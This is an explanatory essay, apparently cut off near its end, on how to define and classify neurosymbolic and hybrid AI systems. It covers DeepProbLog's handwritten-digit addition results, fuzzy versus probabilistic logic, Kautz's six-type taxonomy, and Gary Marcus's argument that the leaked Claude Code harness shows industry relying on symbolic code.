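# Neurosymbolic and Modular Hybrid AI Systems and How to Classify Them

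## What hybrid AI systems are made of

A hybrid AI system joins a neural network to an older kind of program, such as a logic engine, a tree search, a proof checker or a code interpreter, so that both affect the result. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, used neural networks to guide a search through possible moves. A chatbot that writes and runs a few lines of Python to answer an arithmetic question is also a hybrid. Many researchers call such systems "neurosymbolic", though they disagree about which systems the word covers, and others would describe much of the same work as plain deep learning.

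According to Scientific American, symbolic systems were an early front-runner in AI, but more flexible neural networks far surpassed them in the early 2010s, and computer scientists are now trying hard to combine the two. Whether a system is called neurosymbolic matters mostly because people use the label as evidence about the limits of neural networks. If the best systems are neurosymbolic, then perhaps neural networks alone were never going to be enough.

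### Networks and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a network can take the pixels of a handwritten digit and return ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A deep network is a stack of layers. A basic layer multiplies its input h by a table of weights W, adds a set of offsets b and applies a simple non-linear function a, so its output is a(Wh + b). A common choice for a replaces every negative number with zero. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) used a digit network with five layers of weights and about 44,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

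Gradient descent sets these numbers by starting from some initial values and improving them step by step. At each step, the network processes a small batch of examples with known answers, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient shows which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, and each one moves a little that way. In symbols, Θₙ₊₁ = Θₙ − λ∇L, where Θ is the parameters, L is the loss and λ is the step size. Suppose the image shows an 8 and the network gives "8" a probability of 0.2. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. If a step raises the probability to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.20.

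The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole gradient efficiently by working backwards from the output to the first layer. It requires every component between the parameters and the loss to be differentiable, so that a small change in a component's input produces a small, calculable change in its output. This requirement shapes the design of hybrids, and a program that returns only yes or no doesn't meet it.

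### Symbols, rules and the programs that use them

A symbol is a discrete mark with a definite role, like the numeral 7 or a variable in a program. A rule specifies how to derive some symbols from others. In a textbook example from the logic programming language ProbLog, the alarm goes off if there is a burglary, and a person calls if the alarm goes off and that person hears it. Given a burglary and the fact that Mary hears the alarm, the program derives that Mary calls. It would derive the same for anyone else who hears the alarm, without any training examples.

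Search means generating many candidates and comparing them before choosing one, as when a chess program plays out each legal move and the likely replies. A solver finds an assignment, plan or proof that satisfies a formally stated problem. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, use a toy formula in which happiness requires coffee or a publication. Its three true-or-false symbols allow eight combinations, and the formula excludes only the one with happiness but neither coffee nor a publication. A SAT solver determines whether any combination makes a formula true, which is trivial with three symbols and can be very hard with thousands.

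A verifier checks an existing answer, which is easier than finding one. For example, the proof checker for the formal language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It doesn't matter whether a person, a search algorithm or a neural network wrote the proof, which is a large part of why verifiers are so easy to combine with neural networks.

### What each side supposedly lacks

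The traditional argument for combining neural networks and symbolic systems is that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Critics say that neural networks are inexact and fail outside the range of their training data. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) give the example of a network that has learned to add two handwritten digits, or just to return the number it is given. They argue that the calculation should be precise and work for any number, which is easy to achieve with symbols. They also report complaints that networks are opaque, are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and need a lot of data and energy.

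The charge has an older form in cognitive science. Andrew Lampinen's 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* recounts Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument that anyone who understands one sentence can understand another with the same structure if they know the words. They thought neural networks could match that regularity only by implementing a symbolic process.

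The opposite complaint about symbolic programs is that they neither learn nor perceive. A researcher interviewed in Communications of the ACM recalled that the old approach meant expressing all of human knowledge in rules, which proved extremely complicated. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) adds that symbolic methods fail when information is incomplete and become computationally intractable in complex settings. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) reports the same pattern in industry, in its review of methods for forecasting when machines will fail. Methods that learned from data were generally more accurate but needed large labelled datasets and transferred poorly to new environments, while rule-based methods raised many false alarms and needed constant expert tuning. Marcus, in *Even more good news for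 the future of neurosymbolic AI*, recommends dividing the work accordingly, with networks used for pattern recognition and classical techniques used to help with planning and reasoning.

Some of the evidence for this view is old. The review *Is neuro-symbolic AI meeting its promises in natural language processing* used a text completion by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to illustrate that neural networks lack common sense. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more cautious, referring only to an "alleged inability" to combine known parts in new ways. Experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds for current systems.

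### Three ways to add two handwritten numbers

A small task can show the main design choices. The input is two images of handwritten digits, say a 3 and a 5, from the standard MNIST dataset. The output should be their sum, 8.

A single neural network can be trained to add two digits shown in separate images. It takes both images and picks one of the 19 possible sums from 0 to 18. Its training data consist of pairs of images labeled with their sums, with no information about the individual digits or the rules of addition. The network has to fit all 100 possible digit pairs. Adding two-digit numbers requires a new output layer and retraining, because there are 199 possible sums.

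In a pipeline, the programmer trains a network on single labeled digits and passes its best guesses to an ordinary adder. The adder makes no mistakes and handles numbers of any length, so all the errors come from the network. If the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads both digits in a pair correctly about 98% of the time, and all four digits in a pair of two-digit numbers about 96% of the time.

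DeepProbLog instead trains the network through the adder. The training data again give only the sum, with no label on either digit. The programmer writes one rule, that the total is the digit the network recognises in one image plus the digit it recognises in the other. For each image, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit, and the logic program uses them to calculate the probability of the correct sum. Because this calculation is differentiable, the error can be backpropagated through the rule to the network, which learns to recognise individual digits.

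In an extended version of the work, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) compared this design with the single network. The two had the following average accuracies on test images.

| Task | Training examples | One network | Network trained through the adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit numbers | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
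| Two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

The rule adds only a few points when data is plentiful and the numbers are short, but with little data or longer numbers, the system is useless without it. The 67.2% result varied by plus or minus 25 points, so training on 300 examples was unreliable. Manhaeve and colleagues also reused the digit network from the one-digit task in the two-digit program without further training. It scored 93.4%, close to the 94.5% one gets by squaring 97.2%, so the longer task added little difficulty beyond the extra chances to misread a digit.

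The comparison shows that an adder helps a great deal when the only labels are sums. But it leaves out the pipeline, so it doesn't show that training through an adder works better than attaching one afterwards. If labels for single digits were available, the pipeline would very likely do just as well. The case for training through the rule is strongest where nobody has labelled the intermediate steps.

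When labels are missing, a network can learn a solution that obeys the rules but gives the symbols the wrong meanings. Researchers now call this a "reasoning shortcut". When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the written sum with a third image, the network quickly learned to read every image as 0, which satisfied the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. To prevent this, they had to add a term to the loss that penalised giving the same answer every time. In another experiment, images of two coins were labelled only "same" or "different". Without further help, 11% of the training runs learned the intended reading of heads and tails, 33% learned another reading that satisfied the rule equally well, and the rest failed. Adding ten examples with fuller labels raised the share that learned the intended reading from 11% to 92%.

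The designs differ in ways that recur in far larger systems. The first is which part calls the other, meaning starts it and waits for its result. A fixed script runs the pipeline. In DeepProbLog, the logic program runs the network whenever a rule needs a digit. In a language model with a calculator, the network's output determines when the calculator runs.

What passes between the parts also matters. The pipeline passes on a single digit, so the information that a 7 was nearly read as a 1 is lost. DeepProbLog passes on the probabilities of all ten digits, and gradients flow back, even though neither part has access to the other's internals.

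Finally, the symbolic part may act in training, in use or in both. The pipeline's adder acts only after training, whereas DeepProbLog needs its rule at both stages. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a technique that adds a penalty to the loss whenever the network's outputs violate a logical formula. After training, the network can run without the formula.

### Narrow and wide definitions of deep learning

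On a narrow definition, only the network counts as deep learning, not the adder it is trained through. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015), in their conference tutorial *Deep Learning*, defined the subject as machine learning algorithms "based on learning multiple levels of representation / abstraction". The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) refers more concretely to deep neural networks trained with gradient-based methods to capture unknown input-output relationships. The network is essential to this definition because gradients alone don't set deep learning apart, since linear regression also optimises a loss over training data, as *The New Associationism* (2026) points out.

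The wide definition of deep learning emphasises training over network structure. LeCun and Ranzato (2013) described a chain of trainable modules, each turning its input into a higher-level representation, and asked how to make all of them trainable. A later slide by LeCun equates deep learning with the entire machine being trainable. In a January 2018 Facebook post, LeCun wrote that people were building a new kind of software by "assembling networks of parameterized functional blocks" and training them from examples with some form of gradient-based optimisation. That wording does not require the blocks to be layers of a conventional network. However, the post declared "deep learning" dead as a buzz-phrase and proposed "differentiable programming" in its place, so it supports a wide definition of deep learning only because LeCun also conceded there that the new name was little more than a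 rebranding.

The pipeline as a whole doesn't meet even the wide definition, since no gradient passes through its adder. DeepProbLog arguably meets it, though its adder has no parameters to train, because the pooling steps in the digit network have none either and everyone accepts those as part of deep learning. A language model that runs Python is a harder case. Developers can reward the model for code that gives the right answer, but this doesn't change the interpreter, and no gradient passes through it. Calling the whole system deep learning therefore requires a further argument, usually that the interpreter is a tool and no more part of the model than a pocket calculator is part of the person using it.

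### Modular is not the same as hybrid

A modular system has separable parts that exchange data through defined interfaces, and the parts may all be neural. If a programmer splits the digit reader into one network that locates digits on a page and another that classifies them, the result is modular but not hybrid. Manhaeve and colleagues cite a system that is harder to classify, the neural module network of Jacob Andreas and colleagues. It answers questions about pictures by assembling small neural networks for jobs such as detecting objects. The grammar of the question determines how the networks fit together, and one could fairly count that step as symbolic.

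"Hybrid" refers to the kinds of parts a system has, regardless of how clearly they are separated. The pipeline is both modular and hybrid. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb also mention work that performs theorem proving inside a neural network, where it is hard to find any boundary between parts. Knowing that a product contains a dozen components therefore doesn't tell you whether any of them manipulates symbols. Almost every language model in use runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that feeds it text, gives it tools and acts on its output. Under a broad definition, that alone makes it a hybrid.

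### Four answers to the question of what to call them

De Smet and De Raedt reserve the term "neurosymbolic" for systems that integrate neural learning with logical representation and reasoning in one formal model, as DeepProbLog does. Belle and Marcus treat the field as a "broad church", and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page uses the term for giving language models formal reasoning tools. Lampinen holds that a neural network with symbolic tools is still a neural network, because the intelligence lies in the network, not the tools. Others classify systems by how their parts connect. The computer scientist Henry Kautz, for example, identified six types, but Scaraggi and colleagues find several competing schemes and no agreed one.

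## The view that only logic joined to learning is neurosymbolic

The strict view goes back to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, who focused on research that joins neural learning to symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning "in a principled way". By "principled" they mean more than plugging a network into a program. The field they describe tries to prove correspondences between neural models and logical representations, so that researchers can interpret a network's computation in logical terms. De Smet and De Raedt call this "the original and stricter interpretation" of neurosymbolic AI and report that it dominates the field's journal and conference.

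There is a practical reason for defining the term strictly. According to De Smet and De Raedt, researchers mostly build custom systems to score well on the latest benchmarks. This has produced an "alphabet soup" of methods (they tabulate 26) and little understanding of what the methods share. Calling every combination of a neural network and a program neurosymbolic wouldn't help, because the term would cover both a Go player and a chatbot with a calculator without explaining how either works.

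Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) found the same problem when they collected 172 papers from leading language and vision venues for *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. They complain that authors often apply the label "neurosymbolic" to methods that are said to reason but have no symbolic structure. Their rule is looser than De Smet and De Raedt's, though, because it accepts any network with a solver or a set of logical rules attached.

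### The definition

De Smet and De Raedt define neurosymbolic inference as the calculation of a single quantity:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ,ω) b(φ,ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a sentence in a formal language, such as "the two digits add up to 1". An interpretation, ω, gives every symbol a value, for example 1 for the first digit and 0 for the second. The logic function l selects the acceptable interpretations. In ordinary true-or-false logic, it equals 1 when the interpretation makes the sentence true and 0 when it doesn't. The belief function b uses the neural network's outputs to give each interpretation a weight. The measure m sets how much each interpretation counts in the total. If there are finitely many interpretations, each counts once and the integral is a sum. F(φ) is then the total weight of the interpretations that l selects.

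Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1. The network gives a probability of 0.8 that the first shows a 1 and 0.6 that the second does. If the two readings are independent, we can calculate the probability of the sentence "the digits add up to 1" as follows.

| First digit | Second digit | Belief (b) | Accepted? (l) | l × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
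| 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.44, which is the probability that the digits sum to 1.

DeepProbLog computes this kind of sum. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest change to the language ProbLog that would let it use neural networks. ProbLog already attached probabilities to facts, and DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply those probabilities. The rules keep their meaning, and the inference procedure barely changes. Manhaeve and colleagues also wanted purely neural, purely logical and purely probabilistic methods to be special cases of the combined one. A network and a program joined by a few lines of glue code wouldn't meet that standard.

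Oddly, the definition doesn't require a neural network. Any function with adjustable parameters can supply the beliefs, and without a network the formula describes an older field called statistical relational AI. De Smet and De Raedt regard this overlap as a sign that the definition is useful. They also leave open how the system learns, because they define only what it computes. In practice, then, the definition excludes systems mainly through its logical half.

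### Learning from the sum alone

Suppose the training label gives only the sum of the two digits, which is 1. If p is the first probability, 0.8, and q is the second, 0.6, the probability of the correct sum is P = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.44, and the loss is −ln P, or 0.82. The slope of P is 1 − 2q = −0.2 with respect to p and 1 − 2p = −0.6 with respect to q. Dividing by P and changing the sign gives the slopes of the loss, 0.45 and 1.36. Both are positive, so gradient descent lowers both probabilities, with a slope three times as large for the second.

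Suppose training could adjust p and q directly, with a step size of 0.1. One step takes p to 0.75 and q to 0.46, raising the probability of the correct sum to 0.52. Because q is now below one half, the slope for p changes sign and the next step raises p again. The readings drift towards 1 and 0, though nobody has labelled either digit. If the images actually show 0 and 1, in that order, these readings are wrong. The label for this pair can't reveal the error, but other examples can, since a pair that adds up to 0 or 2 has only one possible reading.

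Real training adjusts the network's parameters θ, so the chain rule needs another link:

dL/dθ = (dL/dP) × Σᵢ (dP/dpᵢ)(dpᵢ/dθ)

The logic program supplies dP/dpᵢ, the effect of each network output on the probability of the correct sum, and ordinary backpropagation supplies dpᵢ/dθ. To compute dP/dpᵢ, DeepProbLog compiles the relevant rules into an arithmetic circuit, in which alternatives become additions and joint conditions become multiplications. Each node carries a value and its derivative.

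Because the rules are explicit, a programmer can also add one that describes errors in the data. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80% of the training labels in the digit task with random sums. On clean test data, a single network then scored 8.8%, ordinary DeepProbLog scored 46.4%, and a version whose program allowed for random labels scored 73.2%. That version estimated the share of random labels at 80.3%. In another test, they supplied a bubble sort program that lacked only the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 perfectly, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the programmer had written the rest of the algorithm.

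### What remains of the logic in use

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which every object is an array of numbers. A predicate such as "is a friend of" is a function, typically a neural network, that takes two such arrays and returns a degree of truth. The user can write sentences like "every person has an Italian friend", and training adjusts the networks to make the sentences as true as possible.

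This requires a smooth substitute for "every". *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to business processes such as loan approval, uses the formula

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵏ)^(1/k)

where the uᵢ are the truth values of the n cases and k controls strictness. If three cases have truth values of 1, 1 and 0.4, "every case holds" gets 0.80 when k is 1 and 0.65 when k is 2. As k grows, the value approaches 0.4, the truth of the worst case.

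A degree of truth is different from a probability, as De Smet and De Raedt illustrate with the toy sentence "happiness requires coffee or a publication." Suppose happiness is fully true, and coffee and a publication are each half true. In the fuzzy logic they use, the two halves add up to make the sentence completely true. If the halves were independent probabilities, there would be a one-in-four chance of having neither, so the sentence would hold with probability 0.75.

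Fuzzy values also depend on a rule's wording. "One digit is 1 and the other isn't" means the same as "at least one digit is 1, but not both", and both have a probability of 0.44 given the probabilities above. If one instead treats 0.8 and 0.6 as degrees of truth and uses operators based on multiplication, as Logic Tensor Networks do, the first wording scores 0.40 and the second 0.48.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presents a penalty without this defect, called semantic loss. It is proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a rule, so equivalent rules always get the same penalty. If the rule is that exactly one of the two digits is a 1, the penalty is −ln 0.44, the same 0.82 as before. The developer multiplies it by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual loss. However, *A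 Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, which has to name every fact separately. DeepProbLog's rules contain variables, so one rule covers any pair of images.

Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on digit recognition, using only the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. The rule also applies to unlabelled images, and it pushes the network towards giving one class a high probability. With 100 labelled images, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%, but with all the labels it rose only from 99.34% to 99.36%. A generic penalty for uncertain predictions, which uses no logic, reached 96.3% with 100 labels, so most of the gain didn't depend on the logic. They write that they know of no straightforward way to extend the generic penalty to complicated rules, such as requiring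 a set of road segments to form a valid path.

DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss differ in how much of the logic remains after training. DeepProbLog runs its program for every query, so editing a rule changes the answers immediately. In Logic Tensor Networks, the trained networks make the predictions. A user can still compute how true a logical sentence is under those networks, but nothing forces the predictions to obey it. Semantic loss uses the rule only during training, so the deployed system is an ordinary neural network.

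*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a French research workshop, explains why this matters. A penalty lets the model break some rules to gain accuracy and doesn't guarantee that it will follow them on new inputs. If the logic remains in the system, it can be used to check or reject an output, and a user can trace how the symbols led to the result, though not how the network arrived at the symbols.

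De Smet and De Raedt nevertheless count all three methods as neurosymbolic. The strict label therefore describes a calculation that may happen only during training, so a buyer can't tell from the label whether any logic runs in the product.

### The cost of exact answers

The sum in the worked example is an instance of weighted model counting. The number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of digits, from 100 for two one-digit numbers to 10²⁰ for two ten-digit numbers. No known method solves the general problem quickly in every case. It is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which researchers believe is much harder than finding one.

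Compiling the rules into a circuit helps when the problem has much repeated structure. DeepProbLog needs only 19 circuits for one-digit addition, one for each possible sum, and can reuse them for every pair of images. Evaluating a finished circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case the size grows exponentially with the formula. Even in small experiments by Manhaeve and colleagues, building the circuit took about 0.01 seconds per example for one-digit addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game with four visible cards. Learning to sort took 11 seconds with lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six.

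Some methods avoid the full calculation by sampling interpretations instead of listing them all. Others search through the interpretations and stop early, with a guaranteed range for the answer. In the example above, suppose the program has examined only the two rows in which the first digit is 1. It has accepted a weight of 0.32 and rejected 0.48, so the answer must lie between 0.32 and 0.52. DeepProbLog writes out a complete formula first, but *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) shows how to run DeepProbLog programs with a "logic oracle", a procedure that guides the search.

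A third approach trains another neural network to predict the result of the logical calculation. Repeated queries then take little computation, but because a network has replaced the logic, its errors need checking like any other network's. Marra and colleagues also mention software that runs the circuits faster on graphics processors, though this doesn't remove the underlying combinatorial explosion.

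### Training around a solver

Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that the symbolic part has to be differentiable. Backpropagation needs a differentiable path from the loss to the network's parameters, but the solver doesn't have to be on that path. The test "do these digits add up to 1?" returns only yes or no, so it has no useful slope. The total of 0.44 is still a smooth function of the network's two probabilities, because the test only determines which products are added. The search method DPNL relies on this.

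Another method, EM-NeSy, turns the solver's output into training labels. When the labeled sum of the digits is 1, only two readings remain, with weights of 0.32 and 0.12. The probability that the first digit is a 1 is then 0.32/0.44, or 0.73, and for the second digit it is 0.27. EM-NeSy uses these probabilities as soft labels and trains the network on them in the usual way. The resulting slopes are 0.45 and 1.36, the same as those from differentiating through the rule. With an approximate solver, the slopes would differ, and any guarantees might weaken.

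Abductive learning produces more definite labels by revising the network's readings until they fit the rules, then training the network on the revised readings. If the network read both images as 1, for instance, the method might change the less certain reading to 0. Other methods treat the solver as a black box. They call it several times with slightly altered inputs and estimate a gradient from how its solutions change.

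If developers can train a network around a black-box solver, differentiability can't separate strict neurosymbolic systems from looser hybrids. The remaining difference is whether the network's outputs have a defined meaning in the logic.

### How large these systems get

The strict approach has a partly deserved reputation for working only on toy problems. Delvecchio and colleagues found that researchers often tested new methods on synthetic tasks tailored to the method's strengths, and they refused to draw comparisons from such tests. On realistic benchmarks, the results were mixed. One rule-learning system clearly outperformed a purely neural system at extracting relations between entities from a set of documents. A logic-based system for verifying claims was noticeably less accurate than its neural counterpart, and a system for detecting misinformation in text and images scored a few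 points lower than its counterpart.

Marra and colleagues reject the claim that such methods can't scale, and their best example is protein design. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. A designer may want to control the electric charge, fix particular positions and limit how many kinds of amino acid appear. It is hard to meet such combinations of requirements reliably by sampling from a neural network alone.

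The hybrid method trains on an objective that takes less computation, because it measures how likely each amino acid is given all the others and so avoids a sum over every sequence. A discrete solver then finds the final sequence. According to Marra and colleagues, the training data can include samples with several thousand amino acids interacting at once. That is a far larger problem than digit sums, and the system still uses the logic after training. But Thomas Schiex, one of the paper's authors, helped to build the protein system, so this isn't an outside assessment. The method also reaches this scale by avoiding exact counting. It searches for a good sequence, which is a different task from adding up the probabilities of all acceptable ones.

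Marra and colleagues think academic groups would find it hard in most cases to beat industry to the next "killer app", because private companies have so much data and computing power. They see better prospects in efficiency and in applications that need explicit constraints.

### Whether AlphaGo and a chatbot with Python qualify

On any natural reading of the strict view, AlphaGo is not neurosymbolic. The rules of Go are symbolic, and so is the search that its networks guide, but the system does not evaluate the truth of any logical sentence under weighted interpretations.

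One can try to fit AlphaGo to the formula by treating each complete game as an interpretation, having the logic function accept the legal games that Black wins, and using the network's move probabilities as the beliefs. The formula then gives Black's chance of winning if both sides choose moves at random according to those probabilities. AlphaGo's search instead looks for a strong move against strong replies, which means choosing the best option at each turn. De Smet and De Raedt admit that their formula doesn't directly cover even the simpler task of finding the most likely interpretation. They would have to add a maximisation step. Protein design by solver raises the same difficulty, so the step can't be dismissed as outside the field.

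A language model with a code interpreter comes closer. Python is a formal language with a precise meaning, and the model assigns a probability to every program it could write. If the interpretations are programs and the logic function accepts those that print 42, the formula gives the probability that a randomly drawn program prints 42. But the model never calculates this probability. It typically just writes a program and runs it. More importantly, nobody gives the model a rule that the answer must satisfy, as DeepProbLog's programmer does by stating what counts as a correct sum. The model writes its own program, which may run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

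The formula alone therefore only weakly excludes these systems. De Smet and De Raedt acknowledge that they don't require a strictly logical semantics, and that this reopens the debate over "what it means for a system to be really symbolic". The exclusion depends on the further requirement that the network and the logic be designed as one model, with an agreed meaning for the symbols that pass between them.

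D'Avila Garcez and Lamb, the source of the strict wording, do not insist on the exclusion either. They list two options for neurosymbolic AI: reasoning inside a network, and a network that interacts with a separate symbolic system. They suggest that the second may be the best in practice. When discussing Kautz's six types, they describe AlphaGo as a hybrid whose network is loosely coupled to a symbolic search. Wang, Yang and Wu (2022), in *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI*, go further by including AlphaGo among the neurosymbolic methods they review.

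Someone who holds the strict view can't cite AlphaGo or a chatbot that runs Python as a success for neurosymbolic AI, even if they think both work well. Their evidence for the approach has to come from systems like DeepProbLog and the protein designer.

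## The view that any network joined to symbolic code is neurosymbolic

On the broad view, AlphaGo and a chatbot that runs Python are both neurosymbolic. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) quotes a post by François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles. Chollet thought it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic. He added that AlphaGo was too, and that "these are universally accepted definitions". This usage is common but not universal, since the strict view rejects it. Stefan Szeider, who taught a 2026 course on solvers and language models, called tool use "the neurosymbolic bridge".

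The best-known advocate of this view is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe the field as methods that "combine, enhance or otherwise support" neural networks with reasoning mechanisms. This leaves open what a reasoning mechanism is. In a footnote, they raise the question of whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, then set it aside. The question deserves more attention, because a SAT solver only does logic, whereas an interpreter runs any program, whether it performs logical deduction or just draws a chart.

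### Kautz's six types

In 2020, Henry Kautz gave the broad view some structure by presenting six types of neurosymbolic system at an AI conference. The table is based on *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies*, Arizona State University course slides on his scheme.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbols go in, a network processes them as numbers, and symbols come out | An ordinary language model |
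| 2 | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo |
| 3 | A network turns raw input, such as pixels, into symbols for a reasoning program | NeurASP, which joins networks to a logic program |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge guides the training of a network | A network trained on examples made with symbolic rules |
| 5 | The network's own structure encodes logical statements | Logic Tensor Networks |
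| 6 | A network does the initial reasoning and calls a symbolic search for the hard parts | None on the slides |

Kautz writes type 2 as Symbolic[Neuro], where the brackets mark the part that gets called. AlphaGo fits because its main program searches a tree of possible continuations. When the search reaches a new position, it calls the networks to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Hand-written code applies the rules of Go and keeps the statistics that determine the final move. The networks strongly influence which moves the search explores, but they run only when the search calls them.

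An ordinary language model belongs to type 1 because it has symbols only in its input and output, with no separate reasoning program in between. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. The network's layers transform these numbers into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks the next token from these.

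Type 1 includes the standard example of a purely neural system, which may seem strange in a scheme of neurosymbolic systems. Even people who hold the broad view tend to ignore this type. Arizona State University's slides describe it as generally outside the scope of the course, and Marcus calls GPT-2, an early language model, "a pure LLM".

Type 4, which uses symbolic knowledge to create more training examples, is harder to classify, and the slides raise the question of whether it is truly neurosymbolic. Marcus believes that most modern language models train partly on the output of symbolic rules, though he notes that companies reveal little about this. If type 4 counts, such models are neurosymbolic even when they run without any tools.

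In type 6, Neuro[Symbolic], the network calls the symbolic part, the reverse of AlphaGo. A language model that controls whether a solver runs fits this type fairly well, although the network in Kautz's version calls the search by directing its attention to part of the problem, not by writing a request. Kautz also asks in his slides whether type 6 is just a special case of type 3. But a type 6 network determines whether the symbolic part runs, while a type 3 network can simply pass on its symbols.

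### The argument for giving credit

The case for the broad view is partly historical. Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that AI needs three things from the symbolic tradition. The first is operations on variables, as in y = 3x + 2, which works for any x. The second is structured representation, so that "horse rides astronaut" reliably means something different from "astronaut rides horse". The third is database-like records that keep individuals apart from kinds. He warned that systems without such records would overgeneralise, which he now sees as the cause of hallucinations.

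Prominent researchers opposed the idea. By Marcus's account, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared classical AI's symbols in 2015 to the luminiferous aether, which physicists once wrongly thought carried light. In 2018 Hinton said that recent progress came from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, quotes LeCun's objection that logical reasoning is discrete and so can't be made compatible with gradient-based learning. According to Scientific American, Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, still thinks adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

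Leading companies nevertheless built hybrids. Google DeepMind called AlphaGeometry, its system for olympiad geometry problems, "neuro-symbolic". OpenAI gave its language models a code interpreter in 2023, and Marcus points out that models score better on benchmarks when they can use such tools. He concludes that the industry has vindicated neurosymbolic AI but doesn't admit it, partly because investors prefer to hear that more computing power is enough. He thinks Hinton's influence probably delayed tools like Code Interpreter by years.

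Marcus deserves credit for predicting that combinations would be useful while well-known researchers dismissed them. LeCun's objection also looks weak, since methods such as EM-NeSy can train a network around a solver that isn't differentiable. But Marcus offers no direct evidence that OpenAI's engineers were slow to add an interpreter because of Hinton. A code interpreter also isn't quite what Hinton was mocking, because people supply the interpreter but the language model writes the program that solves the problem.

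The systems companies built also satisfy only part of the 2001 proposal. An interpreter provides variables and exact operations on them, but it doesn't give the language model itself structured representations or records of individuals. Marcus accepts this, and agrees with the AI developer Peter Voss that AI needs far more integration than "a mere bolt-on". He says that core problems such as connecting symbols to their meanings remain unsolved. Belle and Marcus likewise call neurosymbolic methods probably necessary but insufficient. They cite work from 2023 suggesting that language models often lacked the common sense to turn a word problem into a calculation, and didn't reliably understand how to use their tools.

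### What the Claude Code leak shows

Marcus made his boldest claim after Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, a program that uses the company's Claude models to write and edit software. The leak came in an update released on 31 March 2026. According to *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak*, the update included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the source code, and the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reported around 500,000 lines of code, though *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives 163,318. The leak included the harness but not the language model.

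Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, bases his argument on one file, print.ts. He describes its core as 3,167 lines of code, largely a single IF-THEN statement with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He concludes that Claude Code is "not pure deep learning" and infers that Anthropic turned to classical symbolic AI because language models are too erratic to trust when patterns have to be right. He says Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

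The start of the argument is sound. *Claude Code Source Leak* gives the same figures for branches and nesting, and Claude Code plainly isn't a bare neural network. That was already clear before the leak, because the program edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, which a network can't do without other software.

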